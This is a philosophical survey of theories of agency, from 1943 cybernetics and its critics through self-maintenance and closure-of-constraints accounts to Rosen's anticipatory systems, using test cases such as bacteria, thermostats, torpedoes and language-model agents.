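# What makes something an agent: changing one's situation and anticipating what comes next

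## The two conditions and the cases that test them

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that merely has effects. A river carves a valley and the sun dries a field, but neither acts in the sense that a farmer does when ploughing. People are the standard example of agents, but biologists also use the word for animals and sometimes for single cells, and engineers use it for robots and computer programs. Philosophers, biologists and engineers disagree about what distinguishes acting from merely having effects.

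The difference can be hard to see from outside. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compare someone who falls off a cliff with someone who dives from it into the ocean. After the first split second, gravity, wind and air friction move the two bodies in almost the same way, yet only the dive is an action. Barandiaran and colleagues also point out that a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, whereas an agent can fail because there is some norm (a standard, or in simple cases just a goal) that its behaviour may or may not meet.

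Two conditions are the main candidates for what makes something an agent. The first is that it changes its situation to suit itself. Its situation is the circumstances that affect it, including its surroundings and its relation to them. Someone who feels cold and shuts the window meets this condition. The second, stricter condition would require an agent to also anticipate future situations, as someone does when they take a coat at noon because the evening will be cold.

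Taken literally, changing one's situation is far too weak a test of agency, because a falling rock passes it. The rock gets closer to the ground, gathers speed, pushes air aside and may break a branch that would otherwise have stopped it. Every account of agency therefore has to add something to this test, and the accounts differ mostly in what they add.

The words "to suit itself" add two requirements. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the change must come from the system and must also follow a norm of the system's own, and they use two cases to show why. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body and change its position, but they serve no goal, so they fail the second requirement. A kitten warmed by its mother ends up better off, but the mother made the change, so the case fails the first. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system to be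 an arrangement of parts that produce and repair one another.

Supplying its own power doesn't seem to be what separates an agent from the rock, which moves because gravity pulls it. A gliding bird gets nearly all its power from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, yet it would be odd to deny that the bird is doing something. Textbook definitions tend not to explain what counts as doing something. Russell and Norvig's handbook of artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which explains "agent" in terms of "acting". Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition comes closer to the stricter condition, since it requires a system to act so as to affect what it will sense in the future, but it also leaves sensing and acting unexplained.

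### The 1943 classification

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to supply the missing ingredient without relying on words like "act". This short paper by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer became a cornerstone of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Its classification of behaviour includes both candidate conditions, though it does not define agency.

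"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" looks at an object only from outside and ignores its internal structure. It defines output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, input as any external event that modifies the object, and behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. By this definition the falling rock behaves. The paper acknowledges that the term is too broad to be useful unless adjectives narrow it, and most of the paper is devoted to narrowing it.

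They first divide behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object is the source of the energy in its output, even if it took that energy in earlier and stored it. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars. This distinction fits poorly with the ordinary idea of acting, since it makes the soaring bird passive.

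"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper admits that "may interpret" is vague, but keeps the concept because it takes purpose in voluntary action to be a physiological fact. A person who lifts a glass of water selects the goal, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The paper does not attribute purpose to every machine. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without one. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement tends towards no particular final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but one can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. The paper does call a torpedo that seeks its target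 intrinsically purposeful.

The next division concerns feedback, which here means control through error. The gap between where the object is and where its goal is determines the next correction. Engineers call this negative feedback because the signal opposes the deviation. (Positive feedback adds to the deviation, as when a microphone howls because it is too close to its loudspeaker.) The chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* explains this with a flush toilet's tank. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The water then rises, lifts the float and shuts the valve. The valve and the water level affect each other, so cause and effect run in a loop.

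Some purposeful behaviour happens too fast for feedback to guide it. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is probably over before nerve impulses can travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore class the strike as purposeful but without feedback. They also say that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which seems to contradict this. To resolve the conflict, Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in biology, suggests that a signal from the goal must start any purposeful act, but that such signals continue to correct the movement only in some acts.

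Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that steers by the light of a moving target may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot the other way, and swing wider until it misses. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water towards the mouth. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This hypothesis about the brain, drawn from a comparison with machines, helps to explain the paper's influence.

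"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" introduces anticipation only when it divides feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, and the paper finds no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is going. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because smell gives it information about space but not about time. Predictions also vary in order. The cat has to predict one path, the mouse's. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. The paper suggests that other mammals may be limited to low orders of prediction, while humans may be capable of much higher ones.

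The two candidate conditions are far apart in this scheme. Output is the first condition in its simplest form, and the rock has it. Prediction comes several divisions later, after purpose. On the 1943 account, a thing can have a goal and correct its course towards it without predicting anything, as the amoeba does by feedback, so anyone who thinks that an agent must anticipate needs a further argument.

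### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the scheme failed much earlier, at the definition of purpose. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) remarks that even a perfectly still object "behaves" under the 1943 definition if other things move around it. This is a minor point, since the 1943 paper had already conceded that its notion of behaviour was too broad. His main objection is that if a goal is just a final condition in which an object comes to stand in a definite relation to something else, then many processes have goals simply because they end somewhere. Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples. A roulette wheel would count as purposeful once a weight was added to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January, since its final state would coincide with a definite event.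 Taylor also imagined a ship hauling in a torpedo by a rope tied to its nose until the two collide, with the rope correcting the torpedo when it drifts off course.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. Their best argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, concerns a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether it is driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls. They insist that purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from a study of what is inside the thing that acts. They also made a concession, or perhaps just accepted the consequences of their view. As Nahas notes, they revised their classification to allow passive behaviour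 to be purposeful, with a compass and a weighted roulette wheel among the examples.

The car is a good argument against the view that only a human driver could make the pursuit purposeful, because the man on the road has the same reason to run whether or not a human is driving. It is a weaker argument for the definition, because a description that fits both cars can also fit many things that do not act. If the definition counts a compass needle as purposeful, then being purposeful no longer distinguishes things that act from things that are pushed around.

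The idea of feedback holds up rather better against Taylor's examples. The clock has no feedback, whatever one says about its purpose, because nothing corrects it on its way to midnight. The torpedo on the rope is harder. The natural reply is that the rope does the correcting and nothing in the torpedo registers an error, but this depends on how the torpedo works inside, which the 1943 method had set aside. This seems to be the position's main weakness, and many later accounts of agency use a system's internal workings to settle questions that its behaviour alone leaves open. Another objection concerns whose goal it is. The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out, and somebody else chose the torpedo's target.

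### Three meanings of "anticipate"

The stricter condition has a problem of its own, which is that people use "anticipate" for at least three different things.

Many trees drop their leaves as the days shorten, well before the hard frosts. They react only to present conditions, but the response suits conditions that have not yet arrived. Natural selection produced this response, because trees that responded this way survived more winters. This is built-in anticipation, which a designer can also produce.

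Internal prediction also requires a state inside the system that stands for a later condition and affects what the system does now. For example, someone walking downstairs in the dark who expects one more step lands on the floor with a jolt because their body had already prepared for the drop. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based his definition of an anticipatory system on this kind of prediction.

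Planning goes further again, since it involves comparing alternatives, each with its own predicted result. For example, a commuter who hears that the trains are late works out when a bus and a taxi would each arrive, and then chooses between them.

Disputes about whether agents must anticipate often depend on which of these the speaker has in mind, and the confusion is older than cybernetics. In 1916 the psychologist Howard Warren held that purposive behaviour is anticipatory, and compared it to a governor that regulates the speed of a wheel. In the steam-engine version, two spinning weights move outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. But the weights respond only to the engine's current speed. Nahas observes that, from the cybernetic point of view, Warren was confusing plain feedback with feedback that anticipates. A year later the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry distinguished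 the compensating adjustments of a thermostat from preparatory ones, and argued that even preparation falls short of real purpose unless the animal has learned what to do.

The 1943 cat is also ambiguous. It may have an internal state that represents the mouse's future position, but a pursuer can also intercept a steadily moving target by turning to keep it at a constant angle, without forecasting where they will meet. A method that looks only at inputs and outputs will often class both pursuers as "predictive". If built-in anticipation is enough for the stricter condition, trees pass and it excludes very little that is alive, but if the condition requires planning, many animals may fail.

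### The test cases

Six cases put the most pressure on the two conditions.

- A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and its rising hot gas draws in fresh air. It keeps itself going in this way until the wax runs out.
- An oil droplet in water can propel itself when a chemical reaction makes the surface tension uneven from one side to the other. Chemists have made droplets that travel towards the source of a chemical.
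- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so that on the whole it moves towards food. It also builds and repairs its own parts.
- A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below a set temperature. Somebody else picks the temperature.
- A gun that aims ahead of its target is a gun joined to a device that forecasts. During the Second World War Wiener worked on such a device, an "anti-aircraft predictor" that, as Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe it, was to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be moments later.
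- A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It can write out a plan, try part of it, read the result and revise the rest, usually in pursuit of a task that a user has given it.

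## Agents as self-maintaining systems that change their own situation

Of the six test cases, biologists most readily call the bacterium an agent. One explanation is that only its own activity holds it together. If its chemistry stops, it soon falls apart, whereas a broken thermostat stays intact and can be repaired a year later. Several philosophers and biologists have built a theory of agency on this difference. In their view, an agent is a system that continually rebuilds itself and changes its relation to its surroundings in ways that help it keep doing so.

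This view explains whose goal a system pursues, which was a problem in the case of the target-seeking torpedo. Nobody has to give a bacterium the goal of staying in one piece, because a bacterium that didn't do what that takes wouldn't exist. On this view, an agent also doesn't need to forecast. A cell that pumps out excess ions only has to respond to the ions inside it now.

### Kauffman's autonomous agent

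Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Everyone would say it is going to get food, yet it is just a physical system, so he asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. He answers that it must be able to reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

A work cycle is a series of steps in which a system does work and then returns to its starting state, so that it can do the work again. In Carnot's heat engine, the textbook example, hot gas in a cylinder expands spontaneously and pushes a piston. Something must then move the cylinder from a hot body to a cold one, and Kauffman adds a handle to the usual diagram to show this step. In a real engine, gears do this. The piston must also be pushed back, because it doesn't return spontaneously. A work cycle therefore needs its steps to be organised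 as well as a source of energy.

Kauffman then describes an imaginary chemical system that meets both requirements. A strand of DNA six units long joins two three-unit pieces into a copy of itself, a reaction chemists had already achieved in the laboratory. Left alone, this reaction would settle into a balance between copies and loose pieces. In the imaginary system, a molecule called pyrophosphate splits into two phosphates and releases energy, which pushes the copying past that balance. Light then supplies the energy to rebuild the pyrophosphate. Two chemical switches take the place of the gears: phosphate speeds up the copying, and pyrophosphate slows down its own rebuilding. The copying therefore happens in a burst, followed by the rebuilding. Kauffman and his colleagues wrote equations for the system and found that it behaved this way.

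The switches respond to current concentrations, and nothing in the system represents a later state. It is also not obvious that the system acts on its own behalf, since it uses up light and loose pieces of DNA but cannot seek more when they run short. Kauffman concedes that he gets from facts to values by definition, and says that a definition can only be useful or useless, not true or false. Later versions of the account partly address these shortcomings by adding a boundary and a capacity to respond to food or poison.

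Reproduction also seems to be the wrong requirement for agency. Mules are usually sterile, but they act as much as horses do. Counting the reproduction of a mule's cells would make the cells the agents, rather than the mule.

The more durable part of the paper explains how work gets done. Kauffman adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as a constrained release of energy. Hot gas in the open spreads in every direction, but in a cylinder it can only push the piston. The cylinder is the constraint, and it took work to build. In a cell, work and constraints produce each other. The cell does work to make fatty molecules called lipids, which settle into a membrane. It also does work to build an enzyme, which speeds up one of several reactions possible inside the cell. A product of that reaction may drift to a channel in the membrane and give up some energy to open it, which lets in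 ions that set off further work. This continues until the cell has built a rough copy of itself.

### Closure of constraints

Many nonliving systems go through cycles. Water, for example, evaporates, condenses, falls as rain and evaporates again. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) use a distinction between processes and constraints to explain how the cycle in an organism differs from cycles like this one.

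A process transforms things or uses them up. A constraint affects a process but comes through it unaltered. More exactly, C is a constraint on the process that turns A into B, over a time scale τ, if two conditions hold:

- The process that leads to B goes differently under the influence of C.
- Those aspects of C that make the difference stay the same over τ.

Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen. They direct it to the neighbourhood of every cell, and their shape does not change while the oxygen travels. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. The time scale matters because an enzyme changes briefly while it binds to other molecules and decays in the long run.

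Since constraints decay, something has to replace or repair them. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another when the second constrains the process that produces the first. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on the RNA that carries the instructions, because neither is used up in making an enzyme. Closure occurs when these dependences link up so that the constraints maintain one another. A slope guides a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does not maintain the slope. Likewise, the parts of a computer do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

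A cell that builds its membrane and pumps ions shows how this works:

1. The cell's chemistry makes lipids, which form the membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together, and the reactions do not use it up.
2. The membrane also creates a danger. The molecules crowded inside it draw in water, and the cell may swell until it bursts.
3. The cell builds protein pumps and sets them in the membrane. A pump uses energy from the cell's chemistry to push ions out against the direction in which they would drift, which reduces the inflow of water. It ends each round of pumping as it began.
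4. The chemistry therefore makes the pumps, the pumps protect the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemistry going.

The pump is a constraint like the others, except that it acts on the exchange between the cell and its surroundings. In the theory that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed from these ideas, agency consists of the constraints that act on such exchanges. The rotating filaments that a bacterium uses to swim are another example of these constraints.

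Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, uses a still simpler imaginary cell to explain where norms come from. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is the molecule that forms the membrane. A, B and C make one another in a loop, and each turn of the loop uses one F and adds one A. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it. If the membrane lets in food too fast, the cell bursts, and if it lets in food too slowly, the reactions run down. Both processes therefore have a rate that is right for the cell, regardless of what an observer wants from it.

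A tornado lacks most of this. It sustains its own pattern for a while and has effects, but Barandiaran points out that when the weather changes, it can do nothing to survive. It has no parts with different functions, and it doesn't control any of the conditions it depends on. Some critics think that closure is still too easy to satisfy and that simple non-living systems can have it. This objection matters most for flames and droplets, but even if the critics are right, closure is only part of what the theory requires of an agent.

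### Three conditions and three equations

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions. They call them individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system itself, rather than an observer, determines what belongs to it. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever. A cell doesn't need an observer to pick it out, because its parts depend on one another whether or not anyone is looking.

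Interactional asymmetry means that the system does something to the interaction that its surroundings typically do not do. Barandiaran and colleagues consider two simpler ways to express this and reject both. If the agent had to supply the energy, the gliding bird would not count as acting. If changes in the agent merely had to come before changes in the surroundings in a statistically regular way, the measurement would probably miss the difference between a dive and a fall. They settle on the idea that an agent modulates its coupling with its surroundings, and write it as follows:

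dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The left-hand sides of the first two equations are the rates at which S and E change over time, and the functions F and G give these rates. Each rate depends on both S and E, so these two equations are symmetric between system and environment. Q is all the conditions under which the interaction takes place, including ones inside the system, and p is some of those conditions. Δp is a change in p over a limited time T, and the function H gives this change as a result of the system's own state. The last equation introduces an asymmetry because E does not appear on its right-hand side.

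Before a dive, the diver stands on solid ground. A few muscle movements, which are changes in S, alter p so that the ground no longer holds the diver up. The same movements well back from the edge would produce only a small hop, so the result also depends on the rest of Q. If the edge crumbles under someone, p changes in much the same way, but the change comes from E. For the bird, p would include the angle of its wings.

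The equations do not fully establish the asymmetry. The environment still influences the interaction through S, which depends on E in the first equation. For example, the diver may have jumped because a friend shouted. Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as a variable within it. If a modeller treated the angle of the wings as part of S, the asymmetry would disappear from the mathematics, though the bird would be doing the same thing. Barandiaran and colleagues would like a more principled measure but do not have one.

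Nor does the last equation exclude accidents that start inside the body, such as a spasm at the edge of the cliff. That is the job of normativity, the requirement that the change follow a norm that the system generates or has made its own. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
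|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container gives it its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell with water passing in or out by osmosis | Yes | No, the flow is purely physical | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

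Under the full definition, a system is an agent with respect to a particular coupling, or interaction, so the kitten that is not an agent while its mother warms it can be one a minute later when it crawls towards her.

The entry for the tremor is questionable because Barandiaran and colleagues say elsewhere that an activity must involve the system as a whole and not be driven by an isolated mechanism inside it. By that standard, the tremor seems to fail on asymmetry as well. Reflexes are also hard to classify by this standard. A blink protects the eye, but a local circuit produces it with little help from the rest of the body. Barandiaran and colleagues raise the question of reflexes but leave it open.

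The full definition has two parts, neither of which includes prediction. First, the system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Second, the system must modulate its coupling with its environment adaptively, meaning in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

### Where anticipation comes in

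The word "adaptively" makes this definition weak, because a system could satisfy it in one steady environment and still be unable to cope if that environment changed. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the definition, had made a similar complaint in 2005 about earlier theories of self-producing systems. Theorists in this tradition now separate minimal agency from adaptive agency. A minimal agent's organisation enables it to interact with its surroundings in ways that help maintain that organisation. An adaptive agent can also change how it interacts when conditions change. Barandiaran and Moreno, in *Adaptivity*, argue that this requires a regulatory subsystem in addition to a basic metabolism. *E. coli*, for instance, makes large amounts of the enzymes for digesting milk sugar only when that sugar is present and better food is scarce.

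Anticipation appears only with adaptive agency, as one of its more sophisticated skills. This supports the view that a system can be an agent without anticipating anything. But the same theorists hold that every living thing is an adaptive agent. A merely minimal agent would then be simpler than any known organism, and the claim that agency needs no anticipation would depend on hypothetical cells and systems that chemists can build.

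How serious this is depends on what "anticipation" means. Di Paolo describes an action as beginning when the system senses a negative tendency, so the response starts before the damage is done. In that sense, even a simple regulator anticipates damage. But a falling sugar level is a fact about the present and the recent past, so a useful response to it requires only built-in anticipation, like that of the tree that drops its leaves.

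Such responses are often enough because self-maintenance usually leaves some margin. Barandiaran and colleagues note that a system can regulate itself only if there is some distance between a disturbance and the chance to compensate for it. An animal, for example, gets hungry long before it starves. When the margin is small, as when a single night of frost would kill, a system that responds only to damage will respond too late. This gives organisms a good reason to anticipate, but it doesn't show that they must be able to anticipate to be agents.

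### What the theory implies for robots

Many robots sense and move, but none grows its own body. In the simplest organisms, as Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) explain in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, moving and building oneself are two aspects of one chemical organisation. In larger animals that depend on movement, a specialised system for sensing and moving has become partly separate from metabolism, which still has to build and maintain it. A robot has something like this specialised system but no metabolism. Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether engineers could build an organisation like the natural one, and whether agency in artificial systems could rest on different organising principles.

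Theorists disagree about whether and how machines could be agents. Barandiaran notes that present machines need people to design and maintain them, and declines to take them as a starting point. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, argues that making an artificial agent requires studying how biology produced natural ones. Others hold that a robot cannot be an agent because agency requires metabolism. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) includes the objection that they infer what agency could be from the agency we happen to know. The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues is compatible with that objection, because its network of processes may consist of habits or patterns of brain activity as well as chemical reactions. But the definition excludes a system that only optimises a function somebody else has fixed.

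### The rival account: agency as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Denis Walsh's account of agency starts with what a system does, whereas the definition used so far depends on what is inside it. Fulda compares the two approaches in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. On Walsh's account, the signs of a goal are persistence and plasticity. A persistent system keeps to its course towards an end despite disturbances, and a plastic one changes course when the end requires it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, would turn left if the gazelle jumped left and run straight on if the gazelle did. An amoeba hunting smaller single-celled creatures shows a comparable pattern without muscles or a brain. So does *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that switches between several ways of avoiding an irritant in a non-random order.

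Three terms describe this pattern. A goal is a state that the system tends to reach and maintain across a range of conditions. The system's repertoire is the set of responses it could make. An affordance is anything in the system's relation to its surroundings that helps or hinders it in pursuing the goal. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism that can digest it. The three terms are defined by one another. Fulda accepts that this is circular, but he thinks the terms are justified by what they explain.

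They explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. In an ordinary mechanism, a different cause would have led to a different effect, whereas in a system with a goal, a different goal or different circumstances would have led to different means. The cheetah's turning depends on the goal in the sense that the cheetah would have done something else if the goal had required it. This does not require the future to act on the present or the animal to have a picture of the goal, so the rival account does not make forecasting a condition of agency either.

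Fulda has two objections to the organisational account. The first is that it describes only cause and effect, which is the wrong kind of connection. We can know that pumping ions keeps a cell alive without knowing what the cell would have done if pumping had failed, and he argues that we need to know this to say that pumping was what the situation required. The second is that many goals have little to do with staying in existence. An animal that fails to catch an insect, or to lower its temperature slightly, has missed a goal but survives.

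The first objection seems weaker than the second. We could also use a full description of a cell's machinery to work out what the cell would have done if one pathway had failed, because the machinery includes the alternative pathways. The description in terms of goals adds that very different machinery can produce the same pattern, which nobody would notice from studying one cell. Barandiaran, who works on the organisational side, quotes Walsh's analysis with approval and adds that the organism's metabolic organisation holds the pattern together.

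Fulda proposes to combine the two accounts in a similar way, by analogy with viscosity. Honey, water and milk are all viscous, and physicists can define viscosity and use it in their explanations without mentioning molecules. A separate theory explains how molecules make a liquid viscous. The pattern of persistent and flexible behaviour would likewise define agency, and closure of constraints would no longer be part of the definition but would explain how organisms produce this behaviour.

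The guided missile is a problem for this proposal because it persists and adjusts much as the cheetah does. Fulda does not count it as an agent, because its designers gave it its goal. But the pattern of behaviour does not show who set the goal, so he has to exclude the missile on other grounds, such as its history or its internal organisation. He says that a natural agent's goals are intrinsic because they are part of its overall way of interacting with its surroundings, but the same seems true of a missile in flight. The 1943 classification had the same problem with machines. The organisational account avoids it by considering how a system is organised internally, so a combined account that leaves closure out of the definition loses the organisational account's main advantage.

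### Behaviour that does not serve survival

Fulda's second objection remains. It challenges the organisational account's central claim that an agent's basic norm is to stay in existence. The account can easily handle the case of the insect that got away. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to be matters of degree, and they include responses to imbalances that are not themselves dangerous, provided the responses avert more direct threats. An animal that often misses its prey will eventually put its survival at risk, so a single miss can count as a small failure by the same norm.

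Behaviour that shortens life is harder to accommodate. Pacific salmon stop feeding on their way upriver, spawn, and die soon afterwards. Their journey is a clear case of persistent and flexible behaviour, yet it leads to their death. Kauffman can accept the salmon because he includes reproduction in his definition, but then he has to explain how a sterile mule can be an agent. Someone could also say that the lineage maintains itself. That preserves the norm of self-maintenance but seems to make the lineage the agent, even though the individual fish leaps up the waterfall. Walsh and Fulda avoid this problem because they can treat both survival and reproduction as goals without deriving either from the other.

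For human beings, Barandiaran and colleagues reply instead that habits maintain themselves, as bodies do, and that patterns of brain activity and the coherence of a person's conduct perhaps do too. Each can have its own norms, which can conflict with the body's. In smoking, for example, each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so the habit persists even as it damages the smoker's lungs.

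The reply raises a problem, because many patterns sustain themselves. If a tremor persisted through a loop of nerve signals in which each part kept the others going, it might qualify as a self-maintaining pattern with its own norm. The shaking would then satisfy that norm, and the table would have to list it as an action. To prevent this, the theory needs a way to tell which self-sustaining patterns belong to the agent as a whole. Barandiaran and colleagues say that more work is needed to explain how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

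A hunger striker is a harder case for this reply. Someone who refuses food to change a law is not following a habit, and may die as a result. One could say the refusal maintains the striker's identity as a person with certain convictions, but one could say the same about almost anything people do for a reason, and the striker would probably say the point was to change the law. Self-maintenance is a plausible explanation of how the first norms appeared in nature, and it fits the bacterium well, but it is much less convincing as an account of what the hunger striker is trying to do.

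## Agents as systems that anticipate

Anticipation explains the hunger striker's behaviour better than self-maintenance does. The striker refuses food partly because they expect the refusal to put pressure on the government. Some theorists think that every agent must act on expectations, although these may be much simpler than the striker's. In *A Matter of Time*, for example, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make anticipation the difference between an agent and a system that merely has goals.

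The best argument for this view starts with the limits of feedback. A thermostat's setting represents a temperature the room may not have reached yet, so it does concern the future, but nothing in the thermostat links turning on the heating with the room getting warmer. Suppose an electrician wires it to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room is cold, the thermostat will turn the air conditioner on and keep it on as the room gets colder. A person who flipped the wrong switch would soon flip it back, because they expected warm air and felt cold air. The person flipped the switch in order to warm the room, while the thermostat only reacted to the cold. Its reaction is normally useful because somebody wired it to a heater.

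One argument for anticipation is that behaviour is directed at an outcome only if something in the system connects the behaviour to that outcome before it exists. Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) give a more practical reason in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. Perception covers only the present, and anticipation makes up for this by letting a creature prepare for the need to act and for the result of acting. They are describing cognition, though, and a creature might be able to act without cognition.

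Walsh and Fulda would deny that directed behaviour needs an expectation. For them, a cheetah's chase is directed at a gazelle because the cheetah would turn if the gazelle did. This may be enough to explain behaviour that works, but is less clearly enough when an action has the wrong effect, since a system without expectations can register that things are bad but not that its own action has failed.

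### Rosen's definition

In *Anticipatory Systems*, a book he drafted in 1979, Rosen (2012) defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for later. Strictly speaking, he writes, an anticipatory system would be one whose present changes depend on future circumstances, but scientists have usually refused to study such systems because causes don't come after their effects. His definition avoids this problem because the prediction already exists when the system changes, so it can be an ordinary cause.

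With underfloor heating, for example, a concrete floor may take three hours to warm a room, so a thermostat that turns the heating on only when the room is cold will leave it cold for three hours. A controller with a simple model of how the house loses heat can start earlier. At 4 pm the room is at 20 degrees and the temperature outside is falling. From these two temperatures, the controller calculates in a fraction of a second that the room will be at 16 degrees by 7 pm without heating, and it starts to heat the floor. At 7 pm the room is still at 20 degrees. The room never fell to 16 degrees, so that temperature can't have caused the controller to act. The cause was the state of the model at 4 pm, which would have had the same effect if the forecast had been wrong.

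Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, break Rosen's idea down into conditions. A system A anticipates another system B if:

- A contains a model M that captures some aspects of B but not all of them. M influences the part of A that deals with B, and that part does not influence M.
- The present state of M stands for a later state of B.
- A uses M's predictions when it interacts with B.
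- M helps to preserve something that matters to A, such as its organisation.

The second condition has a mathematical form:

encode(T(b)) = T<sub>M</sub>(encode(b))

Here b is the present state of B, and T is the change that B goes through over some period. T<sub>M</sub> is the corresponding change in the model, and "encode" translates a state of B into a state of the model. In the heating example, the left-hand side is the result of letting the house cool for three hours and then entering its temperature into the model. The right-hand side is the result of entering the temperature now and running the model forward. If the model is good, the two results match. T<sub>M</sub> also has to take less time than T, or the forecast arrives too late to be useful. Soto-Astorga and Letelier describe this as a second flow of time inside the system that runs faster than time outside.

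Rosen does not require the model to be good, which seems right, because someone who misjudges the weather has still anticipated it. He also sets aside how the system got the model. The heating controller satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth, since a warm room does nothing to keep the controller in existence. Soto-Astorga and Letelier think that true anticipation in Rosen's sense belongs to a self-preserving organisation. Engineers have used a looser reading. *Toward anticipatory agents* (1994) bases the design of artificial agents on the idea of a system with a model of itself and its environment, without requiring the agents to preserve themselves.

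Rosen also thinks that much, perhaps most, of biology is model-based in this sense, down to the level of molecules. One of his examples is forward activation, in which a substance from early in a chain of reactions speeds up a later step. When cells break down sugar, for instance, a product of an early reaction activates the enzyme for a reaction several steps later, so the enzyme is already working faster when the extra material reaches it. The level of the early substance serves as the model.

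This model consists of only one concentration that rises before another does. Natural selection linked the early substance to the later enzyme, much as it linked shorter days to the dropping of leaves, so this looks like built-in anticipation. But the cell also contains a state that corresponds to a later condition and affects what happens now, which is close to the description of an internal prediction. If a single concentration can count as a prediction, the stricter condition is much easier to meet than it sounds.

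### Expectations that can fail

In *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, Christensen and Hooker (2000) begin with self-maintaining systems and treat anticipation as integral to how these systems work. A self-directed system anticipates how an interaction will go, evaluates it along the way and modifies it to reach its goals. Its anticipation is vague, implicit and tied to a particular context at first, but becomes more explicit as the system learns and builds models. Better anticipation also makes learning more efficient because it helps the system locate its mistakes. A beginner sailor, for example, may only feel that something is off. A few weeks later, they expect the boat to speed up when they loosen the sail, and if it doesn't, they have a much better idea of where to look for the problem.

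Christensen and Hooker call Rosen's analysis pioneering but end with a critical appraisal of it. The two accounts differ most over models. Rosen starts with a system that has a model and asks how the model changes its behaviour. Christensen and Hooker think explicit models come late, built by systems that could already anticipate in a vaguer way. If they are right, a definition that begins with a model describes developed anticipation but not how anticipation starts.

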